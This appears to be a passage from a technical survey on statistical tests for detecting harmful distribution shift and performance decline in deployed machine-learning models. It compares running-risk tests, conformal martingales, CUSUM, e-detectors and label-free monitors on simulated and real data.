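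Podkopaev and Ramdas used 1,000 source cases, which put the upper bound about 2.5 points above the estimated risk. They then ran the test on up to 2,000 target cases in batches of 50, for 20 different shares of class 1, and repeated each run 250 times. Larger shifts needed fewer cases to detect. Bounds that adapt to the variance of the losses detected harmful shifts sooner and more often than Hoeffding's bound did.

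In a second simulation, the share of class 1 started at 25% and rose by ten points after every 200 cases, up to 85%. The test consistently detected the harmful increase. Based on the error rates above, the classifier's current risk exceeded the tolerance from case 401, but an alarm was justified only after about 945 cases, when the running risk exceeded it too. The running risk took longer because its average still included the early, easier cases.

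For real images, a small neural network trained on clean handwritten digits was tested on digits that were blurred, shifted sideways or overlaid with a zigzag. With a tolerance of ten points and 50 runs per condition, only the sideways shift was consistently harmful, although it arguably troubles human readers the least. Five retrained networks gave the same result.

In another experiment, researchers monitored a classifier of everyday images that outputs a set of candidate labels instead of a single one. The loss was 1 whenever the set missed the true label, and the researchers had tuned the sets to miss at most 10% of the time. They added artificial fog at three strengths and set the alarm's tolerance to five percentage points. Only the thickest fog consistently set off the alarm.

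The paper also includes a harmful covariate shift. On the source, one class lies in the middle of the plane and the other on an arc to its right, so a straight line separates them well. On the target, the second class surrounds the first, so the straight line fails. The test detected this after a few cases.

These experiments show that the test can separate harmful shifts from benign ones when labels are available and the shift is large. But in all of them except the simulated drift, the shift was present from the first target case. This is the easiest situation for a running average, because there are no earlier low losses to pull the average down.

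### The test in year 7

The engineers' classifier made 940 mistakes on 8,000 held-out source cases, a pooled error rate of 0.1175. It made 285 mistakes on 1,500 cases from the three later years, so the estimated running risk is 0.19. The difference of 0.0725 exceeds a tolerance of 0.05.

The test compares bounds, however. With $\delta_S=\delta_T=0.025$, Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper bound of about 0.133 on the source risk, and the formula from Howard and colleagues gives a lower bound of about 0.136 on the running risk. With zero tolerance, the alarm would therefore sound near the end of year 7. A tolerance of 0.05 would raise the threshold to 0.183, well above the lower bound.

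If the error rate stayed at 0.26, this version of the test would need about 1,760 cases from the start of year 7 to raise the alarm, which would happen in the middle of year 10. If the engineers had begun monitoring in year 7, about 960 cases would have been enough. A tighter bound would shorten both delays, but including years 5 and 6 would still lower the running risk.

### Any change or only harmful change

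*Retrain or not retrain* (Vovk, Petej and colleagues, 2021) aims to detect a broader class of events by testing whether the data are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the cases is equally probable. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but a sequence whose distribution changes partway through generally is not.

Their method gives each labelled case a score, such as the true label minus the prediction, and ranks it among all the scores so far. The rank, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, is called a conformal p-value. If the cases are exchangeable, the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a gambler who bets against this makes no money on average. The method raises an alarm when the gambler's wealth, called a conformal test martingale, reaches 100. If the cases are exchangeable, the probability of this is at most 1%, by Ville's inequality. The betting bound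 on the risk uses the same mathematics, but its gambler bets against a different hypothesis.

Vovk and colleagues demonstrated the method on models that predict wine quality. They trained the models on 1,000 white wines, ran the martingale over another 1,000 white wines and then switched to red. The table gives the median number of red wines before the martingale raised the alarm, over 1,000 repetitions.

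| Score | Model | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
| Label minus prediction | Neural network | 55 |
| Label minus prediction | Random forest | 70 |
| Label minus prediction | Support vector regression | 156 |
| Size of the error, ignoring its sign | Random forest | 222 |
| Size of the error, ignoring its sign | Support vector regression | 720 |
| Distance to nearest training case, ignoring labels | None | 29 |

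One argument for testing for any change is that every accuracy estimate made before deployment assumes the data will stay the same. Once the data change, those estimates can no longer be trusted, and engineers learn this without having to choose a tolerance. Such a test may also catch a decline that a stable average hides, as the average over 14 conditions may have done for the chest X-rays. A score that ignores labels can also give warning before any losses are known. Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026) defend monitoring the inputs for this reason in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, since labels often arrive late or never.

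Podkopaev and Ramdas reply that unnecessary alarms are harmful and that a martingale's wealth does not show how much worse a model has become. They simulated two slow drifts with the overlapping classes described above. In the first, the share of class 1 rose from 10% to 45%, which implies an average error rate of about 13%, close to the source risk. In the second, it rose from 50% to 85%, which implies an average error rate of about 24%. The martingales behaved similarly in both, even though their score used the true labels and was designed to reflect the classifier's performance.

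Vovk and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection. A score based on prediction errors will not respond to a covariate shift that leaves the model's accuracy intact, and in the wine data the martingale grew fastest for the neural network, whose accuracy fell most. This is only a tendency, however. Their gambler can bet on either low or high p-values, so a model whose errors shrank could also set off the alarm.

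Another of Podkopaev and Ramdas's objections is less fair. They showed that martingales fail when the shift is present from the first case, and often fail when only 100 unshifted cases come first. A martingale can't detect a shift that is present from the start, because a stream of only shifted data is itself exchangeable. But Vovk and colleagues run their martingale over 1,000 or more source cases before any target data, so the comparison tests a procedure they did not propose.

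Both sides acknowledge another weakness. After a shift, the new cases join the pool used to rank later ones, so the shifted distribution gradually becomes a "new normal". In one of the wine experiments, the martingale stopped growing after about 900 red wines. Liu and colleagues avoid this by improving the betting strategy and ranking every new case against a fixed reference set, a method others had introduced. When the shift came after 4,000 to 8,000 unshifted cases, their detector caught it two to five times faster than earlier ones. *Betting on Moments* (2026) also reports faster detection on the wine data with new betting strategies.

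Even a test for "any" change misses some changes, because some data that are not exchangeable still produce evenly spread p-values, as exchangeable data do. *Conformal Blindness* (2026) constructs a drastic change of this kind, which no bet on the p-values can reveal. A test can also raise a false alarm. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) notes that when forecasting errors depend on one another, the monitored scores can inherit that dependence and stop being exchangeable. An alarm may then reflect the order of the cases rather than a new distribution, so Vovk and colleagues suggest adding new cases in shuffled batches.

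In *WATCH*, Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) agree that standard martingales raise unnecessary alarms, but report that methods which track the risk directly tend to be slower or need more data. Their system weights past cases by how common such inputs have become, so a mild covariate shift no longer counts as evidence against the model. In their example of a sepsis predictor, the system adapts if patients become somewhat younger, because the training data contain many young adults. It raises an alarm if a new microbe makes sepsis unusually severe in children, because the relation between age and risk has changed.

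The argument for ignoring harmless change is stronger with ordered domains than in the wine experiment, because successive years nearly always differ a little. The engineers' four source years had error rates between 0.10 and 0.14. If the true rate had been constant, a spread this wide would have had less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring. Their data were therefore almost certainly not exchangeable even before deployment, and with enough labels a test for any change would keep raising alarms that nobody needed to act on.

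Either kind of alarm can occur when the new distribution is inside the uncertainty set, as the higher error rate did at the clinic that drew mostly on South's population. Suppose a new year has the same distribution as year 4. That distribution is in the set because a mixture may put all its weight on one source. A martingale that starts on shuffled cases from all four source years could still detect that the new year differs from the pooled years. The running-risk test with zero tolerance could also raise an alarm, because year 4's error rate of 0.14 is above the pooled rate of 0.1175. With a tolerance of at least 0.0225, the test's null hypothesis would be true for this year, and the chance of an alarm would be at most $\delta$.

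## Telling a sudden rise from slow drift

An alarm from the running-risk test means that losses have been too high on average since monitoring began. It doesn't show when losses rose or how fast, and engineers need to know both to find the cause. If errors tripled within a week, a software update or a new scanner is a likely cause, but if they tripled over three years, the model is probably just out of date and needs retraining.

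### What counts as sharp

Sampling error and ordinary variation can each produce a rise between neighbouring domains, so a definition of sharpness has to allow for both. Let $\hat r_k$ be the error rate on $n_k$ cases from domain $k$, and let

$$d_k=\hat r_k-\hat r_{k-1},\qquad s_k=\sqrt{\frac{\hat r_k(1-\hat r_k)}{n_k}+\frac{\hat r_{k-1}(1-\hat r_{k-1})}{n_{k-1}}}$$

be the change since the previous domain and its standard error. The rise at domain $k$ is sharp if

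$$d_k>c_1 s_k\quad\text{and}\quad d_k>c_2\max_{j<k}|d_j|,$$

where the engineers fix $c_1$ and $c_2$ in advance, say at 3 and 2.

Year 7 in the seven-year example meets both conditions. The error rate rose by 0.10, which is 3.9 standard errors and more than three times the largest earlier change, 0.03 in year 4. The condition on past changes is needed because a large enough sample makes any rise significant. Year 4's rise was 2.9 standard errors with 2,000 labels a year. With 8,000 it would have been 5.7, but it would still have been only one and a half times the rise in year 2.

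*Characterizing Concept Drift* (Webb, Hyde and colleagues, 2015) defines abruptness for distributions instead of losses. A change is abrupt if moving from one stable distribution to the next takes no longer than some limit, which the user sets because it depends on the data. The paper's examples are a market crash, which is abrupt, and a recession, which is not. It also describes "blips", where the old distribution soon returns, as with an online shop's sales on the Monday after Thanksgiving. A blip and a lasting rise look the same on a loss curve until the next domain arrives.

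Sharpness also depends on how wide the domains are. Suppose one model's error rate jumps from 0.10 to 0.40 on 1 July, while another's climbs steadily from 0.10 in January to 0.40 in December. Both have error rates of 0.10 for the year before, 0.25 for the year of the change and 0.40 for the year after. With 1,200 labels a year, each yearly rise is more than seven standard errors. In monthly domains, the jump is a single step of 0.30, while the climb is a series of steps of at most 0.025, each well within the noise of 100 labels.

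### How a running average delays the alarm

Suppose the source risk is 0.10 and a model then passes through 20 target domains with that same risk. From domain 21 onwards its risk is 0.40. With a tolerance of 0.05, the running-risk test is looking for an average above 0.15. After $m$ bad domains the running risk is

$$\frac{20\times0.10+m\times0.40}{20+m},$$

which exceeds 0.15 only when $m>4$. It therefore takes five domains at four times the normal error rate. In general, after $n$ good domains and a jump of size $\Delta$, the running risk exceeds a tolerance $\varepsilon$ when $m>n\varepsilon/(\Delta-\varepsilon)$. After 100 good domains, 21 bad ones would be necessary.

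The test takes even longer, because its lower bound has to exceed 0.15. With 100 labels per domain and the source risk treated as known, the bound from Howard and colleagues exceeds that after about 815 bad cases, in the ninth bad domain.

### CUSUM and changepoint detection

Changepoint detection is the branch of statistics that deals directly with this problem. In its basic form, the data follow one distribution up to an unknown time, the changepoint, and another afterwards. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) surveys the classical methods. The simplest, the Shewhart chart, compares only the latest observation or batch with a limit. It has the best chance of catching a change at the moment it happens, but it discards all earlier evidence, so small changes can go undetected for a long time.

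The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, keeps that evidence for as long as it points upwards. For domain error rates $x_i$ with a normal level $\mu_0$,

$$S_i=\max(0,\;S_{i-1}+x_i-\mu_0-a),\qquad S_0=0,$$

and the alarm sounds when $S_i$ exceeds a threshold $h$. The allowance $a$ makes the sum shrink in normal times, and the floor at zero stops a long good period from building up credit. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* (2024) gives the usual settings as $a=\sigma/2$ and $h=4\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the observations. With 100 labels per domain and an error rate of 0.10, $\sigma$ is 0.03, so $a=0.015$ and $h=0.12$.

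| Domain | Error rate | Running risk | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.10 | 0.100 | 0 |
| 21 | 0.40 | 0.114 | 0.285 |
| 22 | 0.40 | 0.127 | 0.570 |
| 23 | 0.40 | 0.139 | 0.855 |
| 24 | 0.40 | 0.150 | 1.140 |
| 25 | 0.40 | 0.160 | 1.425 |

CUSUM raises the alarm at the first bad domain, and would do so after 100 or 1,000 good ones.

Statisticians judge such methods by two measures. The average run length is the expected time until an alarm if nothing changes. The detection delay is the expected time from the change to the alarm, usually for the worst-case changepoint. Raising the threshold lengthens both. For the settings above, a standard approximation gives an average run length of about 340 domains.

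This guarantee is weaker than the running-risk test's, which limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm, because CUSUM will eventually raise one. *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (2026) points out that an average also allows false alarms to cluster at the start. A detector that raises a false alarm immediately half the time, and after 2,000 domains the other half, has an average run length of about 1,000. *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* (2026) adds that the guarantee is measured from start-up, so it does not necessarily cover a monitor that has already run for years without an alarm.

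In exchange, the delay no longer depends on how long the good period lasted. If engineers know both distributions, the shortest achievable delay for an average run length of $A$ is approximately

$$\frac{\ln A}{D(P_1\Vert P_0)},$$

where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how easily data from the new distribution $P_1$ can be told from data from the old one, $P_0$. Xie and colleagues show that a version of CUSUM built on likelihood ratios attains this for long run lengths. For $A=10{,}000$ cases, a rise in the error rate from 0.10 to 0.40 takes about 30 cases to detect, and a rise from 0.10 to 0.15 takes about 750.

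### Restarting a test at every step

A long period of low error can also delay detection in betting tests. Suppose a gambler bets that the error rate is above 0.15, with stakes suited to a true rate of 0.40. While the rate is 0.10, the gambler's wealth typically shrinks by about a fifth with each case, leaving almost nothing after 2,000 cases. If the rate then rises to 0.40, the gambler needs about 2,350 cases to win back the losses. A new gambler who started at the changepoint would turn one unit into 10,000 in about 50 cases.

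Nobody knows the changepoint in advance, so Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, start a new gambler at every case and add up their wealth. If $L_n$ is the factor by which the $n$-th bet multiplies wealth, the total follows

$$M_n=L_n\,(M_{n-1}+1),$$

and the alarm sounds when $M_n$ reaches $A$. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* describes the same scheme as one gambler who adds a dollar at every step.

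The average run length is then at least $A$. If nothing changes, no bet makes money on average, so the expected total at the alarm is at most the expected number of dollars put in, which equals the expected time of the alarm. The total at the alarm is at least $A$, so the expected time is too. Replacing $M_{n-1}+1$ with $\max(M_{n-1},1)$ keeps only the richest gambler and gives a form of CUSUM. Shin and colleagues prefer the sum when the good period is uneven, because both methods then need the same threshold and the sum reaches it sooner.

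One test of the method used the points difference in each game played by the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team, from 2010–11 to 2017–18. The null hypothesis was an average difference of −1 or worse, and the average run length was at least 1,000 games, more than ten regular seasons. The alarm came during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had rejoined the team. The method needed no model of how the scores vary, only a limit on how large a difference could be.

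A stricter guarantee, that the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most $1/A$, holds if the gamblers' starting sums shrink over time so that they total at most one unit. But late gamblers then start with very little, so the detection delay typically grows with the logarithm of the time before the change.

All these methods need a normal level to test against. *Reducing sequential change detection to sequential estimation* (2023) avoids that need by starting a new confidence sequence at each step and raising an alarm when the sequences no longer have any value in common.

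### Betting on the current risk

Timans and colleagues keep a single gambler and the strict guarantee, but change the null hypothesis to be that the expected loss at every step, given everything before it, is at most a fixed ceiling $\epsilon$. The gambler's wealth follows the same formula as in the betting bound, with $\epsilon$ in place of $m$, and the alarm sounds when it reaches $1/\delta$. If the current risk never exceeds $\epsilon$, the probability of an alarm is at most $\delta$. A single domain with expected loss above $\epsilon$ makes this null hypothesis false, however low the average loss is.

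The delay depends on the stakes. In their experiments the stake is

$$\lambda_t=\frac{\hat\mu-\epsilon}{\hat\sigma^2+(\hat\mu-\epsilon)^2},$$

limited to the range from 0 to $1/(2\epsilon)$, where $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of past losses. This brings the running average back in. In the 20-domain example with $\epsilon=0.15$, the gambler stakes nothing until the mean of all past losses passes 0.15, which takes 400 bad cases. With $\delta=0.025$ the alarm comes after about 610. If only the last 200 losses set the stakes, it comes after about 100.

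Such a window keeps the bound of $\delta$ valid for the whole stream as long as it affects only the stakes, which may depend on the past in any way. If engineers also recompute the wealth from the window alone, the bound covers only each window separately. Timans and colleagues warn that a short window raises the chance of a false alarm.

The experiments covered three kinds of deterioration, with $\epsilon=\delta=0.1$ and 50 runs of each. In the first, a system meant to flag images unlike its training data received a growing share of street-number photographs, up by five percentage points every 200 steps. In the second, a classifier trained on the earlier satellite images from *Wild-Time* was applied to the later ones. The third used records of a ship's turbine as its compressor slowly wore out. The table gives the average delay in steps, with one label per step, alongside the delay for a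 simple running mean.

| Data | History used | Running mean | Betting test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street numbers | all | 408 | 563 |
| Street numbers | last 50 | 77 | 349 |
| Satellite images | all | 166 | 262 |
| Satellite images | last 50 | 101 | 239 |
| Turbine | all | 1,373 | 1,416 |
| Turbine | last 50 | 146 | 394 |

The betting test raised no false alarms in any of these settings, but the running mean often did. On the street numbers with a window of 50, its false-alarm rate exceeded the permitted 10% for 71% of the decision thresholds tested. This running mean was a raw average with no confidence bound, so its false alarms are not evidence against Podkopaev and Ramdas's test. Premature alarms also counted as negative delays in the averages, which makes the running mean look faster than it was.

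The window helped most on the turbine, where a long period of good performance came before a slow decline. Larger batches also shortened the delay but used more labels. On the street numbers with a window of 50, averaging 50 labels per step cut the betting test's delay from 349 steps to 131, which took 6,550 labels.

### Choosing how far back to average

A fixed window is a compromise, since a short one is noisy and a long one includes out-of-date losses. In *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift*, Han, Huang and Wang (2024) use the data to choose the window's length. For each $k$, they average the losses from the last $k$ periods and calculate an allowance for sampling noise, which shrinks as $k$ grows. They then compare this average with the average over every shorter window, and count any difference beyond the two windows' combined noise allowances as bias from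 old data. They choose the window with the smallest sum of estimated bias and noise allowance.

Han and colleagues prove that the resulting error is at most the best window's error bound, up to a constant and a logarithmic factor. After a jump, the method does about as well as if it were given the changepoint. Under steady drift with one case per period, the best window length is proportional to $v^{-2/3}$, where $v$ is the drift per period, and the error is proportional to $v^{1/3}$. Drift that is eight times slower therefore allows a window four times as long and halves the error.

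The constants in the noise allowances matter when labels are scarce. Suppose the 20-domain example uses the allowances from the proof, with an error probability of 0.1. After two bad domains with 2,000 labels each, the method averages only those two and estimates the risk at 0.40. With 100 labels per domain, it averages about 19 domains and estimates the risk at 0.13, because the evidence of a jump is still within the allowances.

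The method also produces an estimate but no alarm. Its guarantee holds at one chosen time, so engineers who check the estimate after every domain also need to correct for repeated checks.

### Slow changes of the same total size

If the error rate climbs from 0.10 to 0.40 by 0.01 per domain instead of jumping, each step is about a quarter of a standard error with 100 labels per domain. A rule that compares neighbouring domains will probably never react, even though the total rise is the same 0.30, because its reference rises with the drift.

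A smoother reference has the same weakness. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) calculates that under steady drift, a fading average, which gives old data exponentially less weight, trails the true value by a constant amount. If the average has an effective length of five domains, the gap in this example settles at 0.04. A jump of 0.30 immediately opens a gap of 0.24. An alarm set at 0.10 would catch the jump but miss the drift, however high the error rate climbed, unless sampling noise triggered it.

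CUSUM's reference is fixed, so it can accumulate small excesses if they exceed the allowance. A common rule sets the allowance at half the change of interest, which is 0.15 for a jump of 0.30. The sum then stays at zero until the error rate passes 0.25. The restarted gamblers with stakes suited to 0.40 are also insensitive to small rises, since their wealth tends to shrink until the rate passes 0.26. Shin and colleagues reduce this problem by averaging over gamblers with different stakes. The insensitivity is sometimes deliberate, as in *Event Correlation and Forecasting over Multivariate Streaming Sensor Data* (2018), which describes the allowance as a way to avoid reporting slow drifts.

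The next table compares the methods on both patterns after 20 good domains, with 100 labels per domain, $\delta=0.025$ for the tests that use it, and no sampling noise. The CUSUM rows use $h=0.12$ and have no separate tolerance of 0.05, which favors the smaller allowance.

| Method | Limit on false alarms | Bad cases before alarm, jump to 0.40 | Alarm under drift of 0.01 per domain |
|---|---|---|---|
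| Running-risk test | probability of ever | about 815 | domain 27 of the drift, at 0.37 |
| CUSUM, allowance 0.015 | average run length | 100 | domain 6, at 0.16 |
| CUSUM, allowance 0.15 | average run length | 100 | domain 20, at 0.30 |
| Betting test, all past losses | probability of ever | about 610 | domain 24, at 0.34 |
| Betting test, last 200 losses | probability of ever | about 100 | domain 12, at 0.22 |

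Both CUSUM settings catch the jump equally fast, so a trial on sudden changes alone would not reveal the 14-domain difference between them.

Gradual change is also harder to detect in experiments on real data. Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, inserted sudden and gradual changes into seven data streams and ran 14 detectors on them. Most detectors had lower median scores on the gradual changes, even though the deadline for a valid detection was counted from the end of the transition. However, their classifier kept learning throughout, so it could adapt to a gradual change and keep its errors down, whereas a frozen model's errors would show the change more clearly.

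A method can detect a slow change and still get its timing wrong. In one simulated example, *A Change Dynamic Model for the Online Detection of Gradual Change* (2022) found that standard changepoint models detected the start of a gradual change very late and marked its end too early.

Whether a test assumes an abrupt or a gradual change may matter less than the reference it uses. *Fully Functional Weighted Testing for Abrupt and Gradual Location Changes* (2026) notes that a test designed for an abrupt change may lose power under a gradual trend. But in simulations from *Detection of mean changes in partially observed functional data* (2025), when drift began a quarter of the way or halfway through the data, a test designed for linear drift was typically only slightly more powerful than one designed for a jump. Those tests work on a complete sample, so their reference cannot move along with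 slow drift.

Engineers can therefore use a fixed reference to detect a rise and neighbouring domains to judge how sudden it was. For the seven-year classifier, the choice of reference changes when CUSUM raises an alarm. With the usual settings and the pooled source error rate of 0.1175 as the reference, the alarm comes in year 6, just before the sharp rise, because years 5 and 6 were both somewhat worse than the source average. If the reference is year 4's rate of 0.14, the alarm comes in year 7.

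## Monitoring when labels are late or missing

The alarms for year 7 were possible only because the engineers had 500 true labels for that year. Labels often take longer to arrive. A lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower defaults, and a hospital may never confirm some diagnoses. Every test described so far still works if labels arrive six months late, but its alarm comes at least six months late too, and the tests cannot run if no labels arrive.

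Engineers commonly monitor the inputs instead of the loss, although an input shift does not always harm the model. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, add that the same shift can come from a changed population or from a fault in the software that prepares the data, and these two causes need different repairs. Other researchers have looked for substitutes for the loss, each of which needs an assumption in place of the missing labels.

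### Correcting model-made labels with a few true ones

Suppose the engineers can afford to label only 50 of the 500 cases in year 7. An error rate of 0.26 estimated from 50 cases has a standard error of 0.062, which is too large for the estimate to be of much use. A second model could label all 500 cases at once. Some of its labels would be wrong, but the engineers could use the 50 true labels to estimate how far these mistakes distort the error rate.

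Zhang and colleagues build this correction into the running-risk test. At step $t$ the monitor has $n$ cases $(x_i,y_i)$ with true labels and $N$ cases $\tilde x_j$ without. The second model, or label-maker, produces a label $\hat y(x)$ for any input. The estimated risk of the monitored model $f$ is

$$\hat R_t=\frac{\eta_t}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\ell\bigl(f(\tilde x_j),\hat y(\tilde x_j)\bigr)+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Bigl[\ell\bigl(f(x_i),y_i\bigr)-\eta_t\,\ell\bigl(f(x_i),\hat y(x_i)\bigr)\Bigr],$$

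where the weight $\eta_t\ge 0$ sets how much the model-made labels count. Say the classifier disagrees with the made labels on 20% of the unlabelled cases and on 18% of the labelled ones, and is truly wrong on 26% of the labelled ones. With a weight of 1, the estimate is $0.20+0.26-0.18=0.28$.

The estimate is unbiased even when the made labels are bad. Both groups of cases come from the same distribution, so the expected loss against made labels is the same in each. The estimate adds this loss for one group and subtracts it for the other, both times multiplied by $\eta_t$, so the two terms cancel on average and leave only the true loss. For the terms to cancel, the engineers must set $\eta_t$ from earlier steps, because a weight that depended on the current cases could be correlated with their losses.

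Good made labels reduce the variance. The best weight is

$$\eta_t^*=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(u,\tilde u)}{(1+n/N)\operatorname{Var}(\tilde u)},$$

where $u$ is the loss against the true label and $\tilde u$ the loss against the made one. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the two, this weight multiplies the variance of the labels-only estimate by $1-\rho^2N/(n+N)$. With a correlation of 0.8, the engineers' 50 labels are worth about 118. With a correlation of 0.3 they are worth about 54. Nobody knows the covariance in advance, so Zhang and colleagues estimate it from the previous 60 steps.

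The corrected estimate can fall anywhere between $-\eta_t$ and $1+\eta_t$. At a weight of 1, this range is three times as wide as that of an ordinary loss, which loosens the confidence bound. The method therefore beats using true labels alone only if the label-maker's labels reduce the variance enough to offset the wider range. With a poor label-maker, the adaptive version performed about as well as true labels alone, and a fixed weight could do worse.

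In the image test, the monitored network classified small photographs while the noise in them gradually increased. At each step, the monitor received one image with its true label and 15 unlabelled images, which a much deeper network labelled. The risk crossed the limit at step 600. The alarm came at about step 760, compared with about 800 using the true labels alone. In a second version, the monitored network labelled the images itself, and the alarm came at about step 760, compared with about 790 using the true labels alone. Self-labelling only works with a loss that uses the model's probabilities, such as squared error, because the model's predicted classes always match its own labels.

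In the language-model test, a small model answered questions from standard benchmarks. From step 200 it received harder questions, which a larger related model had answered incorrectly. The risk crossed the limit at step 280, and the alarm came at about step 500 with the correction and 530 without it. The choice of label-maker noticeably affected the timing. With the weight fixed at 1 and the weakest label-maker, the alarm came at step 528 on average, hardly earlier than with no label-maker. With the adaptive weight and the strongest label-maker, it came at step 450.

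The delay fell modestly, by 40 steps out of 200 in the image test and by 30 out of 250 in the main language-model test. The monitor still follows a running average, so it reacts slowly. Zhang and colleagues also allowed a false-alarm probability of 25%, and a stricter limit would delay all of these alarms.

The false-alarm guarantee assumes nothing about whatever produces the labels, but it requires true labels at every step for cases that represent the current distribution. The method therefore helps when labels are scarce but does little when they are late. Zhang and colleagues also tried a stream with labels only at every $k$-th step. To bound the risk between labeled steps, they had to use a label-free method and accept its assumption about errors.

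### Estimating errors without new labels

In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) train a second model to predict the first model's errors from the inputs. They train it on held-out source cases, for which the true errors are known. This can be easier than the original task, since the second model only has to identify the kinds of case on which the first tends to make errors.

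The estimators were poor, explaining less than 30% of the variation in the true errors on the tabular data, so Amoukou and colleagues use only the ordering of the predicted errors instead of averaging them over the target cases and running the usual test. They flag every case whose predicted error exceeds a threshold, chosen on source data to catch as many high-error cases as possible while at most 20% of the flags are false. Then they track the share of flagged cases.

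For a classifier, the argument runs

$$P_t(\text{mistake})\;\ge\;P_t(\text{flag})-P_t(\text{flag, no mistake})\;\ge\;P_t(\text{flag})-P_0(\text{flag, no mistake}),$$

where $P_t$ is an average over the target steps so far and $P_0$ refers to the source. The first inequality is arithmetic. The second is an assumption, namely that false flags are no more common on the target than they were on the source.

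Suppose the estimator flags 15% of source cases, 3% falsely and 12% correctly, and then flags 30% of target cases. If false flags still make up at most 3% of cases, as assumed, the classifier errs on at least 27% of target cases. But the same flags could occur if all the extra ones are false, in which case the correct ones still make up 12% and the classifier may be no worse than before.

The largest experiment used four tabular datasets, on house prices, bicycle hire, credit and health. Amoukou and colleagues removed certain kinds of cases from the training data and gradually brought them back after deployment, which produced 7,273 shifts. Their flagging test caught 83% of the harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. A test based on the simple average of predicted errors caught 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false. These results aren't fully comparable because each test had its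 own standard of harm, defined by running that test with true labels. Under these standards, 2,971 shifts counted as harmful for the flagging test but only 1,218 for the averaging test, so the averaging test had fewer chances to raise a correct alarm.

In a more natural trial using census data, the researchers trained a model for each US state on 2014 data to predict whether a person earned over $50,000, then applied it to the other states and to later years. The flagging test caught 48% of the harmful shifts, and 1.9% of its alarms were false, while the simple average caught 1% of the harmful shifts. The test's alarms were therefore reliable here, but it missed about half of the harmful shifts, so the absence of an alarm was not a reliable sign that a shift was harmless.

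Amoukou and colleagues also checked their assumption against the true labels and found that it held in only about half of the shifts. Where it failed, the excess of false flags was often below one percentage point, which explains why the test still behaved well. Engineers could recover the guarantee by subtracting an allowance for this excess, but they would need labels to choose the allowance.

*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) flags likely mistakes using the deployed model's own uncertainty instead of a second model. This uncertainty is one minus the probability the model assigns to its top label. The method needs a slightly weaker assumption, because false flags on the target may exceed those on the source as long as unflagged mistakes on the target make up the difference. The probabilities need not be accurate if mistakes tend to have higher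 uncertainty than correct answers. Schirmer and colleagues report reliable detection without false alarms across several datasets and kinds of shift. In Zhang and colleagues' image test, however, this monitor never raised an alarm during the period they examined, even though the risk had crossed the limit.

### Disagreement between models

Many models can fit the same source data about equally well. Where they disagree about a new input, the source data does not determine the answer, and the deployed model's prediction depends partly on chance. In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) use this disagreement to build a monitor called D3M, which works in three steps.

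1. **Train.** They train a network whose last layer outputs a probability distribution over the scores for each label. Sampling from it produces alternative predictions that are also plausible given the source data.
2. **Calibrate.** They draw a batch of held-out source inputs, sample many alternative sets of predictions, and record the highest share of inputs on which any set differs from the model's own answers. Repeating this for many batches shows how much disagreement is normal.
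3. **Deploy.** They compute the same figure for a batch of new inputs and raise an alarm if it is above, say, the 90th percentile of the normal figures.

The monitor needs no labels after deployment and no access to the training data. The main alternative, Detectron, trains new models to disagree on each batch, which is slower and requires keeping the training data. The table shows the share of harmful batches each method detected, with false alarms limited to 10% per batch.

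| Shift | Method | 10 inputs | 20 inputs | 50 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart-disease records from other hospitals | D3M | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| | Detectron | 0.24 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Newly collected photographs | D3M | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| | Detectron | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.83 |
| Tissue slides from other hospitals | D3M | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| | Detectron | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

D3M's detection rate varied widely on the heart records, with a standard deviation of 0.33 over ten runs using 50 inputs. Its 10% limit on false alarms also applies to each batch separately, so repeated checks push the overall chance of a false alarm above 10%.

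Every batch in that table came from a harmful shift, so the table cannot show whether D3M raises alarms for harmless ones. Nguyen and colleagues found some evidence on this in hospital records. They trained a model on admissions before 2018 to predict death within 14 days, and applied it to later half-years. Performance hardly fell, and D3M raised few alarms compared with the other methods. When they trained on patients aged 18 to 52 and added older patients to the test data, performance dropped clearly and all the methods detected the shift.

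Amoukou and colleagues are more sceptical of disagreement. They compared Detectron with their own test on the health data, using batches of 2,000 to 8,593 cases. Detectron caught 96% to 98% of the harmful shifts, but about 60% of its alarms were false. Their own test caught 40% to 74% of the shifts, and 2% to 4% of its alarms were false. They also describe a case where the data move to a new region and the deployed model remains perfectly accurate there. An alternative model can match the deployed model on the source and still disagree with it in the new region, because no source cases there constrain the alternative.

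The theory behind D3M shows that harm implies disagreement under certain assumptions, but it gives no usable guarantee that disagreement implies harm. Suppose the true labelling rule stays the same and belongs to the class of models under consideration. If the deployed model becomes worse on the target, the true rule is itself an alternative that fits the source and disagrees with the deployed model more on the target. For the converse, Nguyen and colleagues require disagreement to increase by at least $2(\kappa+\epsilon)$, where $\epsilon$ is a bound on source error and $\kappa$ bounds the total variation distance, the largest difference in probability that the two input distributions give to any event. But disagreement is itself an event, so its probability can increase by at most $\kappa$, and the condition can never hold for a real shift.

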